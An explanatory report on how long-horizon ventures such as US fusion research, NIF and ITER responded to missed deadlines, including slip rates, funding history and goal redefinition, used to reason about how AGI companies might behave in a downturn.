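# How long-horizon technology ventures behave when their deadlines pass: fusion energy, earlier AI research, driverless cars and what they suggest about AGI companies

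## What counts as a missed timeline, and why fusion is compared with AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best-known AGI companies, are all working towards it, though they describe the goal differently and Anthropic's leaders mostly avoid the term. As of December 2026 AI is advancing quickly, so none of these companies has yet been through a downturn, a lasting fall in the money available to the field. If a downturn came because progress had stopped or investors had lost patience, the companies might keep pursuing AGI, become ordinary product companies that sell the AI they already have, or close.

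Older ventures offer the nearest thing to evidence about how AGI companies would behave after missing their deadlines. In several fields, organizations have promised a technology they expected to transform the world, missed their own dates, and had to decide what to do next. AI research went through two earlier funding collapses, and driverless car companies have missed a string of launch dates. Fusion energy has the longest record. The US government has paid for fusion power research since 1951, according to *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), an essay from the Washington think tank IFP, and no fusion machine has yet made more electricity than it used. Some people on online forums conclude that AGI companies would carry on in the same way. Whether that follows depends on what fusion researchers promised and what their sponsors were paying for.

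### What fusion is, and what it means for it to work

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus collide hard enough, they form a helium nucleus and a free neutron. These products weigh slightly less than the original nuclei, and the missing mass is released as energy. The helium nucleus carries 3.5 million electronvolts of that energy and the neutron carries 14.1 million (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021, *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*). Because the helium nucleus has an electric charge, it can stay in the fuel and help to keep it hot. The neutron escapes because it has no charge, taking four-fifths of the energy with it. A power plant would have to absorb the neutrons in the surrounding structure and turn the resulting heat into electricity.

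Nuclei repel one another, so the fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees before enough of them fuse. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons, and no solid container can hold it. Magnetic confinement holds the plasma in place with magnetic fields, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Inertial confinement compresses a small fuel pellet, usually with lasers, so fast that it fuses before it flies apart. Kim Budil, who directs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, described lasers as "hot and fast" and tokamaks as "low and slow" at a meeting in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026).

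Both routes have to meet conditions that the physicist J. D. Lawson worked out in 1955. The fuel must be hot enough, regardless of its density or how long it holds together, and the product of that density and time must also be large enough. A tokamak can therefore use a thin plasma if it keeps the heat in for long enough, while a laser implosion needs enormous density because the fuel holds together so briefly.

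Researchers then score the result by its scientific gain, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel or target. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical plant would need a Q of about 20 with magnetic confinement and about 100 with inertial confinement. Q has to be that high because it leaves out energy used or lost elsewhere in the plant, including the energy lost in producing the beam or heating power.

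That omission makes a large difference for the best shot so far. On 7 April 2025, the National Ignition Facility (NIF), Livermore's giant laser, delivered 2.08 megajoules of light to a target and got 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy back, a Q of 4.13 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) compares this record with the electricity the lasers draw for each shot, about 300 megajoules. NIF has no generating equipment. If it did, and could turn a third of all the heat into electricity, the efficiency Lawson assumed, the 10.7 megajoules of fusion energy and spent laser light would yield 3.6 megajoules of electricity for every 300 consumed.

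The general rule, which follows from a formula in Wurzel and Hsu, is that a plant breaks even on electricity when

driver efficiency × generating efficiency × (Q + 1) = 1.

The Q a fusion machine needs to power itself depends on how efficiently it delivers energy to the target. NIF's laser turns about 0.7% of its electricity into light on the target, so it would need a Q of roughly 430. *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025) describes a machine planned by the company Pacific Fusion that would use pulses of electric current instead of lasers and deliver 10% of its stored energy to the target area. At 10%, the break-even Q falls to 29.

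"Ignition" is more ambiguous, because it has two definitions. In Lawson's sense, a plasma ignites when its own fusion products heat it faster than it loses energy, so that it needs no outside heating. A 1997 review by the US National Academies defined ignition for laser fusion as getting more fusion energy out than the laser puts in, or Q above 1. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) applies both definitions to NIF. A shot in August 2021 met Lawson's by starting a burn that spread through the fuel, though Q was only about 0.7. No shot met the 1997 definition until December 2022, when one reached a Q of 1.5. Livermore could therefore have truthfully dated ignition to either year.

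Magnetic machines have not ignited by any definition. The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, set the tokamak record for Q, 0.64, in 1997. In 2023 it released 69 megajoules in one shot, eight times NIF's best, with a Q of 0.37. Both laboratories hold a fusion energy record, but neither record involves the net electricity a power plant must produce, meaning more electricity than the whole machine consumes.

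### Persistence, and the two kinds of stall

In this report, an organization persists if it still spends most of its effort on its original goal after the deadline has passed. A fusion laboratory that survives by making medical isotopes has not persisted, even if its finances are healthy.

It may also keep the project but quietly replace the promised result with an easier or vaguer one. This is called goal redefinition. Fusion has some protection against it, since an electricity meter would show whether a plant makes net power. AGI has much less, because a company can define the term for itself. It could choose a definition that its latest model already meets and announce that it had achieved AGI, and outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise.

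A project may have a second mission, a purpose other than its headline goal that gives a sponsor reason to keep paying. NIF's is unusually clear, because its ignition shots produce data and test conditions for maintaining US nuclear weapons. IFP credits this military use with helping to sustain funding for laser fusion. Such a sponsor may be content to continue even as a power plant gets further away, so its continued funding is weak evidence that anyone believes in the power plant. For an AGI company, the obvious second mission is revenue from current products, which fusion laboratories never had.

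The reason a date slipped also matters. A stall is technical if the work has funding but is not producing results, and financial if researchers know what they want to try next but cannot pay for it. The American officials who planned the magnetic fusion programme in the 1970s made this distinction in writing, listing need, intent and funding as "policy variables" and the results of physics and engineering as "technical variables".

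People disagree about which kind of delay fusion suffered. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan blames a lack of money. He argues that budgets collapsed when oil prices fell, and the field stagnated for twenty years although the physics was not impossible. He directs a fusion research centre at Columbia University and is arguing for more funding, so his account calls for some caution. IFP's essay puts more weight on the physics, because the conditions for fusion are extraordinarily hard to create and plasmas behaved worse than early theory predicted. Funding alone doesn't easily explain NIF, where ignition took until 2022 even though its builders got their money and finished the laser in 2009. The two causes also reinforce each other, since slow results make a budget easier to cut and cuts slow the results further.

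The difference between a financial and a technical stall could matter a lot for AGI companies. Staff who run out of money can still believe in the goal and look for someone to pay for it. When technical progress stalls, they have reason to doubt the goal itself, and that is probably when they would be most tempted to redefine it.

### The slip rate

The slip rate is the number of years by which a predicted date moved later, divided by the number of years that passed between the old prediction and the new one. At a rate of 0, the date stays the same. At 1, it moves a year later every year, as in the old joke about fusion; physicists in the 1970s were already describing a reactor as "always just 20 years away". Above 1, the remaining wait gets longer. Between 0 and 1, the event gets closer, but more slowly than forecast. If a rate *s* stayed constant, something predicted for *H* years ahead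 would take *H* ÷ (1 − *s*) years, so a ten-year forecast would take twenty years at a rate of 0.5 and a hundred at 0.9.

The Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) had a demonstration reactor running in 1998 in its reference case. The National Academies' *Bringing Fusion to the U.S. Grid* (2021) called for a pilot plant producing net electricity between 2035 and 2040. The target date for American fusion thus moved 37 to 42 years in 45 years, a slip rate of 0.82 to 0.93. The U.S. Department of Energy (1985), looking back on the goal of those years, gave a rounder date of 2000, which lowers the rate to between 0.78 and 0.89.

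The remaining wait did shrink, but only from 22 years in 1976 to between 14 and 19 in 2021. If the slip continued, the plant would arrive around 2100 at a rate of 0.82 and around 2306 at a rate of 0.93. These dates are not forecasts, but the gap between them shows that a slip rate close to 1 is of little use for predicting an arrival date.

The two milestones are also different machines. The 1976 demonstration reactor was supposed to lead directly to commercial plants. The pilot plant is more modest. *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (Hsu, Wurzel and Subramanian, 2026) describes it as producing, for example, more than 50 megawatts of net electricity for over three hours. That is closer to an earlier step in the 1976 plan, an Experimental Power Reactor that would make net electricity and that the plan's reference case finished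 in 1991. Measured from that 1991 date, the slip rate is about 1.

| Starting point in the 1970s planning | Years moved by 2021 | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration reactor, 1993 (early end of the planners' range) | 42–47 | 0.93–1.04 |
| Demonstration reactor, 1998 (reference case) | 37–42 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Demonstration reactor, 2000 (the later round date) | 35–40 | 0.78–0.89 |
| Demonstration reactor, 2005 (late end of the range) | 30–35 | 0.67–0.78 |
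| Experimental Power Reactor, 1991 | 44–49 | 0.98–1.09 |

The 1998 date also may not count as missed, because the planners tied each date to a budget and warned that at the lowest level of funding a practical system "might never be built". The 2021 date is only partly a prediction, since the National Academies committee worked back from the electric utilities' plans for 2050 and called its own schedule aggressive. A year later the White House announced a target of the early 2030s. Taking that as 2032 cuts the slip rate since 1976 to 0.74, although no power plant was any nearer. The slip rate measures how far official targets drift, so a government can lower it by announcing an earlier target.

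### What fusion can show about safety

Fusion machines do carry hazards. Tritium is radioactive, and a plant has to breed, store and handle it. The escaping neutrons make the reactor's structure radioactive. Large machines also store a lot of energy. NIF's capacitors, for example, hold 330 megajoules, about as much as 80 kilograms of TNT releases.

These are industrial dangers, and they are smaller than those of nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that powers today's reactors. In 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration wrote that a fusion reaction cannot run away. A fission core keeps producing heat after shutdown and can melt if it loses its coolant, but the agency expected no such problem in a fusion plant. It also expected fewer and shorter-lived radioactive by-products, and no weapons-grade material to steal. The agency was promoting a fusion programme, but Paz-Soldan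 repeats its main point half a century later, that a fusion plant has no risk of meltdown. US regulators have since decided to govern fusion plants separately from fission reactors.

This limits the comparison with AGI. Safety culture is how an organization weighs hazards against schedule, reports problems and acts on warnings in practice, and pressure from a slipping deadline might well damage it. At a fusion laboratory the damage could go unnoticed for decades, because the worst likely accident would be local. A clean safety record would therefore be weak evidence that the staff had resisted the pressure, and even weaker evidence about companies whose own leaders warn that their technology could do harm on a vast scale.

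### The ventures nobody remembers

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be noticed. If a hundred ventures miss their deadlines, and ninety of them close within a few years and are forgotten, someone who later studies the ten well-known ones will find that all of them persisted, when only one in ten of the original group did.

Fusion is exposed to this error in two ways. The field as a whole may owe its survival to government funding. IFP's essay argues that private backers would have stopped in the 1950s, as soon as experiments showed that plasma was hard to confine. Lyman Spitzer, who started the Princeton programme, had assumed that work would end in that case, but governments kept paying. If the argument is right, fusion's seventy years are mostly evidence about how governments behave, whereas AGI companies depend on investors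 and customers.

The same thing happened within fusion. The 1976 planners also had dates for alternatives to the tokamak. They thought that a magnetic mirror, a straight tube with stronger fields at its ends, could lead to a demonstration reactor by 2004, and that a theta pinch or some other design could do so by 2007. The government later cancelled its large mirror machine before it had run any experiments. Anyone who asks today whether "fusion" persisted will think first of tokamaks and lasers and leave out the mirror researchers.

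## The US magnetic fusion programme, 1951 to today

Lyman Spitzer, a physicist working on the hydrogen bomb, started the American programme in 1951. He became interested in fusion power after Argentina's president, Juan Perón, announced that his country had achieved it. The claim was false, but within months the Atomic Energy Commission agreed to fund secret reactor research at Princeton, and laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore joined the following year. According to IFP's history, Spitzer expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible and, if it was, to have a prototype power reactor within a decade. He had some reason for hope, since physicists had built the first fission reactor only four years after discovering fission.

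Plasma was much harder to hold than he had assumed. His first machine was a stellarator, a closed tube with magnets wound around it to keep the plasma off the walls. It reached about half the expected temperature, and the plasma leaked away far faster than theory predicted. Larger machines leaked too. Annual spending rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958. That year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union declassified their work, which showed that none of them had solved the problem.

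Forecasts stayed optimistic all the same. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* revisits a forecast that the fusion researcher David Rose gave Science News in February 1968. Rose said that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, between 1993 and 2003. Later in 1968 the optimists got some evidence. Soviet researchers reported that their tokamaks had reached 10 million degrees and held the plasma's heat for up to 20 milliseconds, compared with one million degrees and one millisecond in Princeton's best stellarator. British physicists confirmed the Soviet result with a laser thermometer in 1969, and Princeton rebuilt its stellarator as a tokamak.

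### Oil shocks and the 1976 plan

In 1970 magnetic fusion was still a research programme costing about $30 million a year. Then OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, cut production in 1973, and energy became a matter of national security. In *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future*, Conn (1999) recalls that researchers suddenly had to answer the question "What can you deliver, and on what timetable?" He worked in the field from about 1970 and later chaired the government's fusion advisory committee.

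At the end of 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission called the laboratory leaders to Washington and told them that the next big machine could cost no more than $100 million. Oak Ridge had been studying a tokamak that would ignite, but it would have cost far more. Princeton won with a cheaper design that aimed only for breakeven, a scientific gain (Q) of 1. This became the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), which eventually cost more than $300 million, partly because of inflation. Officials settled for an easier goal because of the price, even while budgets were growing tenfold.

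Robert Hirsch, who had run the government's fusion office, began a planning exercise in December 1975, and a committee chaired by Stephen Dean carried it out. The resulting 1976 plan of the Energy Research and Development Administration set out five levels of effort, called "Logics", each with its own date for a demonstration reactor.

| Logic | Pace | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from fiscal 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
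|---|---|---|---|
| I | Level-of-effort research | Perhaps never | No total |
| II | Moderately expanding | 2005 | 16.2 |
| III | Aggressive (reference case) | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV | Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

Going slowly would not have saved money. Logic II would have cost $1.5 billion more than Logic IV because the government would have had to pay for laboratories and staff for twelve more years. Only the crash programme would have cost much more, since it meant building more machines in parallel. But the faster schedules needed very large budgets early. In the reference case, annual spending had to reach $755 million by 1982 and pass $1 billion in 1994, all in 1978 dollars.

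### The 1980 Act

The Iranian revolution of 1979 brought a second oil shock and gave fusion's supporters in Congress their chance. Mike McCormack, a representative from Washington state, introduced a bill to speed up the programme. The Energy Department opposed his first version as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). A revised bill passed, and President Carter signed it on 7 October 1980. In his *Statement on Signing H.R. 6308* (1980), Carter said there was "considerable confidence" that a controlled fusion reaction could be achieved.

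The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* set a national goal of running a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. By 1990, the Department of Energy was to operate an engineering device for testing reactor components with a plasma heated largely by its own fusion. Congress found that "the funds made available rather than technical barriers" were limiting progress. It called for the budget to rise by 25% in both 1982 and 1983, and to double within seven years, not counting inflation.

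The Act set a date close to the one in the 1976 plan, but for a less ambitious plant. The 1976 planners wanted a demonstration reactor that would produce electricity at a competitive price, whereas under the Act the plant "need not be economically competitive".

The Act also authorized very little money, covering only fiscal 1981 and leaving every later year to the ordinary budget process. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes it as calling for a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort, but the statute contains no such sum.

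Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office reported in *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983) that the 1982 budget was 8% below the promised level and the 1983 budget was 24% below it. By then the Energy Department had dropped both the engineering device and the demonstration plant, and planned a single test reactor somewhere between the two. It had also failed to send Congress the management plan that the Act required by January 1982. Dean writes that the Act's provisions were never implemented. This is true of the important provisions, although the department did complete an assessment of staffing needs.

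The Reagan administration, which took office after the signing, believed that government should pay for long-term research and leave demonstration plants to private industry. Oil prices also fell almost 70% in real terms between 1981 and 1986. The administration cancelled or cut back most demonstration projects in solar, wind and shale oil. Conn thinks fusion fared better, because its supporters could still present it as long-term science.

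### The budget after inflation

Magnetic fusion funding peaked in nominal terms in 1984, at $468.5 million, according to IFP. Consumer prices had risen by about 70% since 1977, so the 1984 budget was smaller than the 1977 one in real terms. Funding had therefore begun to fall in real terms before the Act.

| Fiscal year | Budget ($ million) | In 1978 dollars | Reference case of the 1976 plan, in 1978 dollars | Source of budget |
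|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 316 | 340 | 304 | IFP |
| 1982 | 451 | 305 | 755 | GAO |
| 1984 | 469 | 294 | 648 | IFP |
| 1995 | 365 | 156 | 1,041 | Dean |
| 1997 | 225 | 91 | 703 | Dean |
| 1999 | about 220 | 86 | Demonstration reactor already running | Conn |

The budget fell by three-quarters between its high point in 1977 and its low point in 1999, from about $1.6 billion a year to about $410 million in 2024 dollars.

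### Two machines that closed

The Mirror Fusion Test Facility (MFTF-B), a straight-tube magnetic mirror at Livermore, was the programme's backup in case the tokamak failed. In 1983 Energy Department officials told GAO that they would show whether mirrors worked before choosing a design for the next reactor. Livermore finished the machine in 1986 for nearly $400 million, and the department mothballed it the next day. The department then cancelled the project without running any experiments, and never showed whether mirrors worked.

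Conn writes that the department could not afford to operate both MFTF-B and TFTR, and that smaller mirror machines were performing below expectations. Lack of money therefore forced the department to give up one of the two, and the disappointing mirror results contributed to the decision to close MFTF-B. In 1976 the planners had already noted that recent designs for mirror reactors assumed a Q of only 1.0 to 1.1, which they hoped to double or triple. At a Q of 1.1, a plant needs a combined driver and generating efficiency of about 48% just to power itself.

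TFTR lasted longer. The 1976 planners expected it to start in mid-1981, but it produced its first plasma in December 1982. The department hoped for breakeven in 1986, but TFTR never reached it. In 1994 it set a record by producing 10 megawatts of fusion power, at a Q of 0.3.

Princeton spent these years designing a successor. The department cancelled the Compact Ignition Tokamak, which was meant to reach ignition, in 1990. The smaller Burning Plasma Experiment was cancelled in 1991. Congress's budget cuts in the mid-1990s ended the Tokamak Physics Experiment, which was smaller still, and also closed TFTR. Dean's 2002 article, *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research*, dates TFTR's closure to 1998, but his 2004 paper dates it to 1997. The later date probably comes from the American withdrawal from ITER, the international reactor project, which happened in 1998 and which Dean mentions alongside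 the closure. IFP's count of 15 years of operation also fits 1997.

### From an energy programme to a science programme

In 1990 an expert panel under Guyford Stever, a former presidential science adviser, recommended a new target of 2025 for the demonstration plant. The budget was supposed to rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. But Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and set about balancing the federal budget. Magnetic fusion was an easy target because petrol was cheap and the programme was asking for a new tokamak costing about $1 billion and a share of ITER, which would cost about $10 billion. The programme had also cut back most of its other designs to protect the tokamak, so critics could say it had chosen too early.

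Congress cut the fusion budget from $365 million in 1995 to $244 million in 1996 and $225 million in 1997. It also told the department to stop working to a schedule and concentrate on the underlying science. Conn's advisory committee then drew up a "restructured fusion energy sciences program" with no target date for a power plant. The department removed most of the industry members from the committee and added "Sciences" to the committee's name. Fusion also moved from the federal budget's energy account to its science account. Michael Holland, the White House's fusion budget examiner, said in 1999, "We see fusion as a science program and not an energy technology program."

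This was an unusually open case of goal redefinition, because the sponsor ordered it. Many of the researchers still wanted a power plant, but Holland's office now judged them on scientific excellence, which they could demonstrate every year without getting closer to building one.

The restructuring seems to have stopped the budget's fall. Congress raised funding by about 14% for fiscal 2000, the first increase in five years. Conn credits the restructuring, although he was assessing his own committee's work. Researchers also revived some of the designs they had neglected, and in 2001 a National Research Council panel judged the programme's science to be "easily on a par" with other leading areas of physical science. Conn does not count the jobs or publications saved, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge, but the laboratories did survive. Princeton's outlived TFTR, and its staff now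 help review the work of private fusion companies.

The programme lost most of the work needed to build a power plant. The United States gave up its only tokamak able to burn deuterium and tritium, that machine's planned successor and, for five years, its place in ITER. Dean called what remained of the engineering programme "a skeleton of what it once was". Some of the losses affected safety research. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, fusion researchers had put more effort into materials that would not become very radioactive under neutron bombardment, because they needed to show that fusion would be cleaner than fission. In 1997 the president's science advisers warned that the budget was too low for the United States to play a significant part in an international programme to develop these materials. The cut put nobody in danger, since there were no fusion plants, but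 it shows that safety research had no special protection when money ran short.

### Was the problem money?

Dean, like Paz-Soldan, attributes fusion's delays to a lack of money. In 2002 he wrote that fusion had been ready for engineering development for more than twenty years and blamed "a weak-willed government" for the delay.

The budget figures support his argument. If Congress had kept funding at the 1977 level, adjusted for inflation, the programme would have received about $7.1 billion in 1978 dollars between 1978 and 1998. The reference case required $15.5 billion, and the actual total was well below $7.1 billion. Nobody should have expected a demonstration reactor in 1998 with that funding.

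The dates also slipped most while funding was falling short. Between the 1976 plan and the Stever panel's 1990 report, the target for a demonstration plant moved from 1998 to 2025. That is 27 years in a 14-year period, a slip rate of 1.9. Between 1990 and 2021 the target moved only another 10 to 15 years, a rate of 0.3 to 0.5, though the 2021 target was for the more modest pilot plant.

But none of this shows that the money would have been enough. In 1976 the ions in the best tokamaks were about a tenth as hot as a reactor needs. Experimenters were heating plasmas with beams of 0.3 megawatts, while a reactor might need 100 megawatts. Theorists expected plasma to lose heat differently at higher temperatures, but nobody had yet tested this properly. Even so, under the reference schedule the department would choose its next big tokamak in 1979, two years before TFTR was due to start.

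The planners knew that this was a gamble and that the date depended on the physics as well as the funding. At the reference case's level of effort, they expected a demonstration reactor in 1995 if the physics went well and in 2005 if it went badly. If the results were poor enough, they set no date and planned only a reassessment in 1982.

The physics then proved difficult. TFTR reached the temperature, density and confinement time needed for fusion, but never all at once, according to IFP. Neither it nor its European and Japanese rivals broke even in the 1980s. Some of the biggest improvements were accidents. German researchers found a much better way of confining plasma in 1982, and TFTR's staff doubled their confinement time in 1986 after cleaning the vessel unusually thoroughly. The Japanese machine could not reproduce the German result and eventually had to be rebuilt. These difficulties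 are hard to reconcile with the 1980 Act's finding that only a lack of funds was limiting progress.

Some insiders also overstated the results. Conn and Dean both wrote that the large tokamaks had reached breakeven or come close to it. European and Japanese researchers reported Q values above 1 in the 1990s, but they extrapolated these from deuterium runs by calculating what a mixture with tritium would have produced. The highest Q any tokamak has achieved with tritium is JET's 0.64.

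Even the men behind the 1976 plan later disagreed. Dean, who chaired the committee, defended its approach for decades. Hirsch, who had started the planning and pushed for TFTR, said in 1985 that the tokamak was probably impractical as a reactor because its geometry was too complicated.

Only building the missing machines could have settled the question. Dean thinks the Compact Ignition Tokamak would probably have ignited, and he may be right. But even after ignition, engineers would still have had to build a plant that could breed its own tritium and survive years of neutron damage. The machine might also have exposed a new instability, in which case the funding would have let researchers discover it sooner.

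The budget cuts are also weak evidence of what Congress thought of the physics. Conn argues that outside events caused every large rise and fall in fusion's funding, and that good results never produced a big, lasting increase on their own. His best example is laser fusion, whose budget jumped in the 1990s because the United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons underground. If he is right, Congress might have cut magnetic fusion even if the experiments had gone well. Lack of money is enough to explain why the demonstration reactor planned for 1998 was never built, but it doesn't show whether a fully funded one would have worked.

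### Back to energy, with private money

The science programme lasted about twenty years before it began to turn back towards energy. By the late 2010s several private fusion companies had each started to raise more than $100 million. Around 2018 their new trade body, the Fusion Industry Association, began lobbying for a scheme modelled on NASA's support for commercial rockets. Hsu and colleagues, who helped design the scheme while at the Energy Department, describe its origins. Congress authorized the scheme in the Energy Act of 2020 and gave the department's fusion office the additional mission of supporting a competitive fusion industry. The department launched the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program in September 2022.

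The programme pays a company only after reviewers have verified that it has met an agreed milestone, so the company bears the cost of failure. Each milestone has a fixed price, and the company must cover more than half of the total cost from non-federal sources. Some milestones are technical, such as testing a magnet to a set performance, while others are as simple as providing a bank statement to show that the company can afford the work. After five years, each company should have either a preliminary engineering design for a pilot plant or a large improvement in its machine's performance. The programme does not pay for building the plant.

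When the department chose the companies, scientific and technical merit counted for 30% of the score. The other 70% did not directly measure whether the machine would work. Commercial prospects and the strength of the business counted for 30% each, and energy justice and diversity for 10%. The department had expected to choose three to five companies but chose eight, working on five different designs. One of them, Realta Fusion, is developing a magnetic mirror, the design Livermore never got to test in MFTF-B.

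Congress has again appropriated less than it authorized, providing $200 million by 2026 of the $415 million authorized for 2021 to 2027. By September 2026, four years after the launch, the department had committed $115.1 million to the eight companies and paid them $36.5 million. The same companies had raised about $5.3 billion from investors, with Commonwealth Fusion Systems raising nearly three-quarters of it.

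Hsu and colleagues report that the department's contracting officers opened negotiations with terms written for projects that the government mostly pays for, and the companies refused them. Negotiations then stalled for six months until the Energy Secretary's office stepped in. The department did not have all eight agreements in place until June 2024, a year after it had announced the winners. By then some companies had finished their first milestones.

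The worst fault was probably in the agreements. Many companies removed technical work from their milestones so that the government would have no claim on the resulting inventions, even though the programme was supposed to help with that work. Companies that wanted to collaborate with a national laboratory sometimes waited more than a year for a contract, and had to start again with each new laboratory. Reviews and payments tended to take months. In September 2026, 28 months after signing, many of the companies were still negotiating their milestones for the second 18-month period.

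The designers still think the programme has been worthwhile, mainly because a successful government review reassures investors who can't judge the physics. Some companies asked to join without being paid. Since the selection, the eight have raised more than $25 privately for every federal dollar committed, or more than $7 if Commonwealth is left out. Hsu and colleagues admit they cannot prove the programme caused any of this, and two of the three now have financial interests in some of the companies. They want much larger federal payments, of hundreds of millions of dollars for each leading company. They concede that at the present scale the paperwork may eventually cost the companies more than the money is worth.

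## ITER, the international reactor project

ITER is a tokamak under construction at Cadarache in southern France, and the largest fusion experiment anyone has attempted. It is meant to release 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a scientific gain (Q) of 10, for 300 to 500 seconds at a time. No tokamak has yet reached a Q of 1. ITER will have no turbines, so even if it succeeds completely, someone else would still have to design and build a power plant.

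The project grew out of a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. In November 2006 the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed its founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006). A Council of the seven members oversees the ITER Organization and must agree unanimously on the total budget and the choice of director-general. Europe pays for almost half of the construction, and the other six members split the rest equally, at about 9% each.

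According to Nuclear Engineering International, ITER's members deliver nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings rather than money. Each member has a Domestic Agency that orders parts from its own companies and ships them to the site in France. European and Korean manufacturers, for example, divided up the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will surround the plasma. Governments can therefore spend their contributions at home, but the director-general is accountable for the quality of parts that the agencies order.

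### Dates and costs

By 1998 the partners had a design for a much bigger machine, which would have reached ignition and released about 1,500 megawatts. They balked at the price of about $10 billion and told the engineers to halve it. The target for the smaller machine was a Q of 10 instead of ignition. This was goal redefinition, though the partners did it openly and before construction began.

Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* that ITER was originally expected to cost €5.9 billion and start in 2016. The expected start has remained about ten years away ever since.

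| Plan | First milestone | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | First operation, 2016 | 10 |
| 2010 | First plasma, about 2020 | 10 |
| 2016 | First plasma, December 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | Start of research operation, 2034 | 10 |

Between 2006 and 2024, the planned date of ITER's first milestone slipped by 18 years, a slip rate of one year per year. But ITER also changed the milestone. The "first plasma" in the 2016 schedule was a low-power test, with years of further assembly to follow. According to Becoulet, ITER's chief scientist, the 2024 plan instead begins with 27 months of research on a more complete machine. Nuclear Engineering International reports that ITER dropped the old milestone because meeting it would have required running a machine with known defects.

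The new first milestone is harder than the one it replaced, and comparing the same milestones across both schedules shows smaller delays. The 2016 schedule had operation with deuterium and tritium starting in 2035, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* (2024), and the 2024 plan has it starting in 2039. That is a delay of four years over the eight years between schedules, a slip rate of 0.5. Full magnetic energy, the point at which the magnets run at their design strength, moved from 2033 to 2036, a rate of about 0.4. Dropping first plasma as a milestone also helped ITER present the new schedule more favorably, since it could now cite delays of three and four years instead of nine.

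The cost is harder to determine. According to Feore, the construction estimate was about €20 billion by 2016. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors warned that Europe's contribution alone had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion. Yet Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) relays a figure of €22 billion for the whole project. The last two figures can't measure the same thing, because Europe pays less than half the total. The auditors may have counted more than construction. The members also divide the work using agreed value estimates, which can differ from what their suppliers charge. If the other members' costs were in proportion to Europe's, the total would exceed €50 billion.

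Construction is now going well. On 25 and 26 November 2026 a crew of more than 100 lowered the seventh of nine modules into the machine pit. The load was about 1,400 tonnes and had less than 5 centimetres to spare on each side at the tightest points. Each module contains a sector of the vacuum vessel, its thermal shield and two magnet coils. Europe had delivered its last vessel sector in October, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). ITER expects to install the last two modules by spring 2027, about six months ahead of the 2024 plan. It must then align the sectors and weld them into one sealed chamber.

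### Why no member could easily stop it

The ITER treaty barred members from giving notice of withdrawal for the first ten years. Hoist Magazine's *ITER evaluates progress of construction, manufacturing & assembly* (2021) dates the organization's formal establishment to October 2007, so the earliest a member could give notice was October 2017. The European Union, as host, has no right to withdraw. Any other member that leaves still owes its whole share of the construction cost and, if it leaves once ITER is running, a share of the decommissioning cost too. A government that leaves during construction therefore saves only the later costs, and it loses its vote.

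Leaving would also hurt companies at home. Marc Lachaise, who directs the EU's Domestic Agency, told the European Parliament in late 2023 that his agency had signed more than €6 billion of contracts since 2007, with over 900 companies and research organizations in 24 European countries. Fusion for Energy's *Addressing ITER's great challenges* records his remarks. Many of those companies would object if a minister proposed to stop paying for ITER.

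Governments also value the prestige of ITER. Japan and Europe both wanted to host the reactor, and Europe won by making concessions. It promised to support a Japanese candidate for director-general and to let Japanese firms supply some of the parts Europe had undertaken to provide, worth about 10% of the construction cost. It also accepted more Japanese staff than Japan's contribution would have justified, as the European Commission explained when it proposed the treaty. Governments that bargain this hard for a place in a project don't give it up readily. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia is still a member despite EU sanctions.

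The bill is also easy to overlook. Six of the seven members each pay about a tenth of the construction cost, spread over decades and mostly to their own companies. No finance ministry has to approve the whole sum. Closing the project early would also require all seven members to agree.

The United States left ITER in 1998, after Congress had cut its fusion budget, and returned five years later. The European Union, Japan and Russia carried on without it and finished the cheaper design. This showed that the others could continue without a large partner, but the treaty did not yet exist, so the United States was leaving a design study and owed nothing for construction. No member has used the treaty's exit terms, which have allowed notice of withdrawal since 2017, and all seven were still in the project in June 2026.

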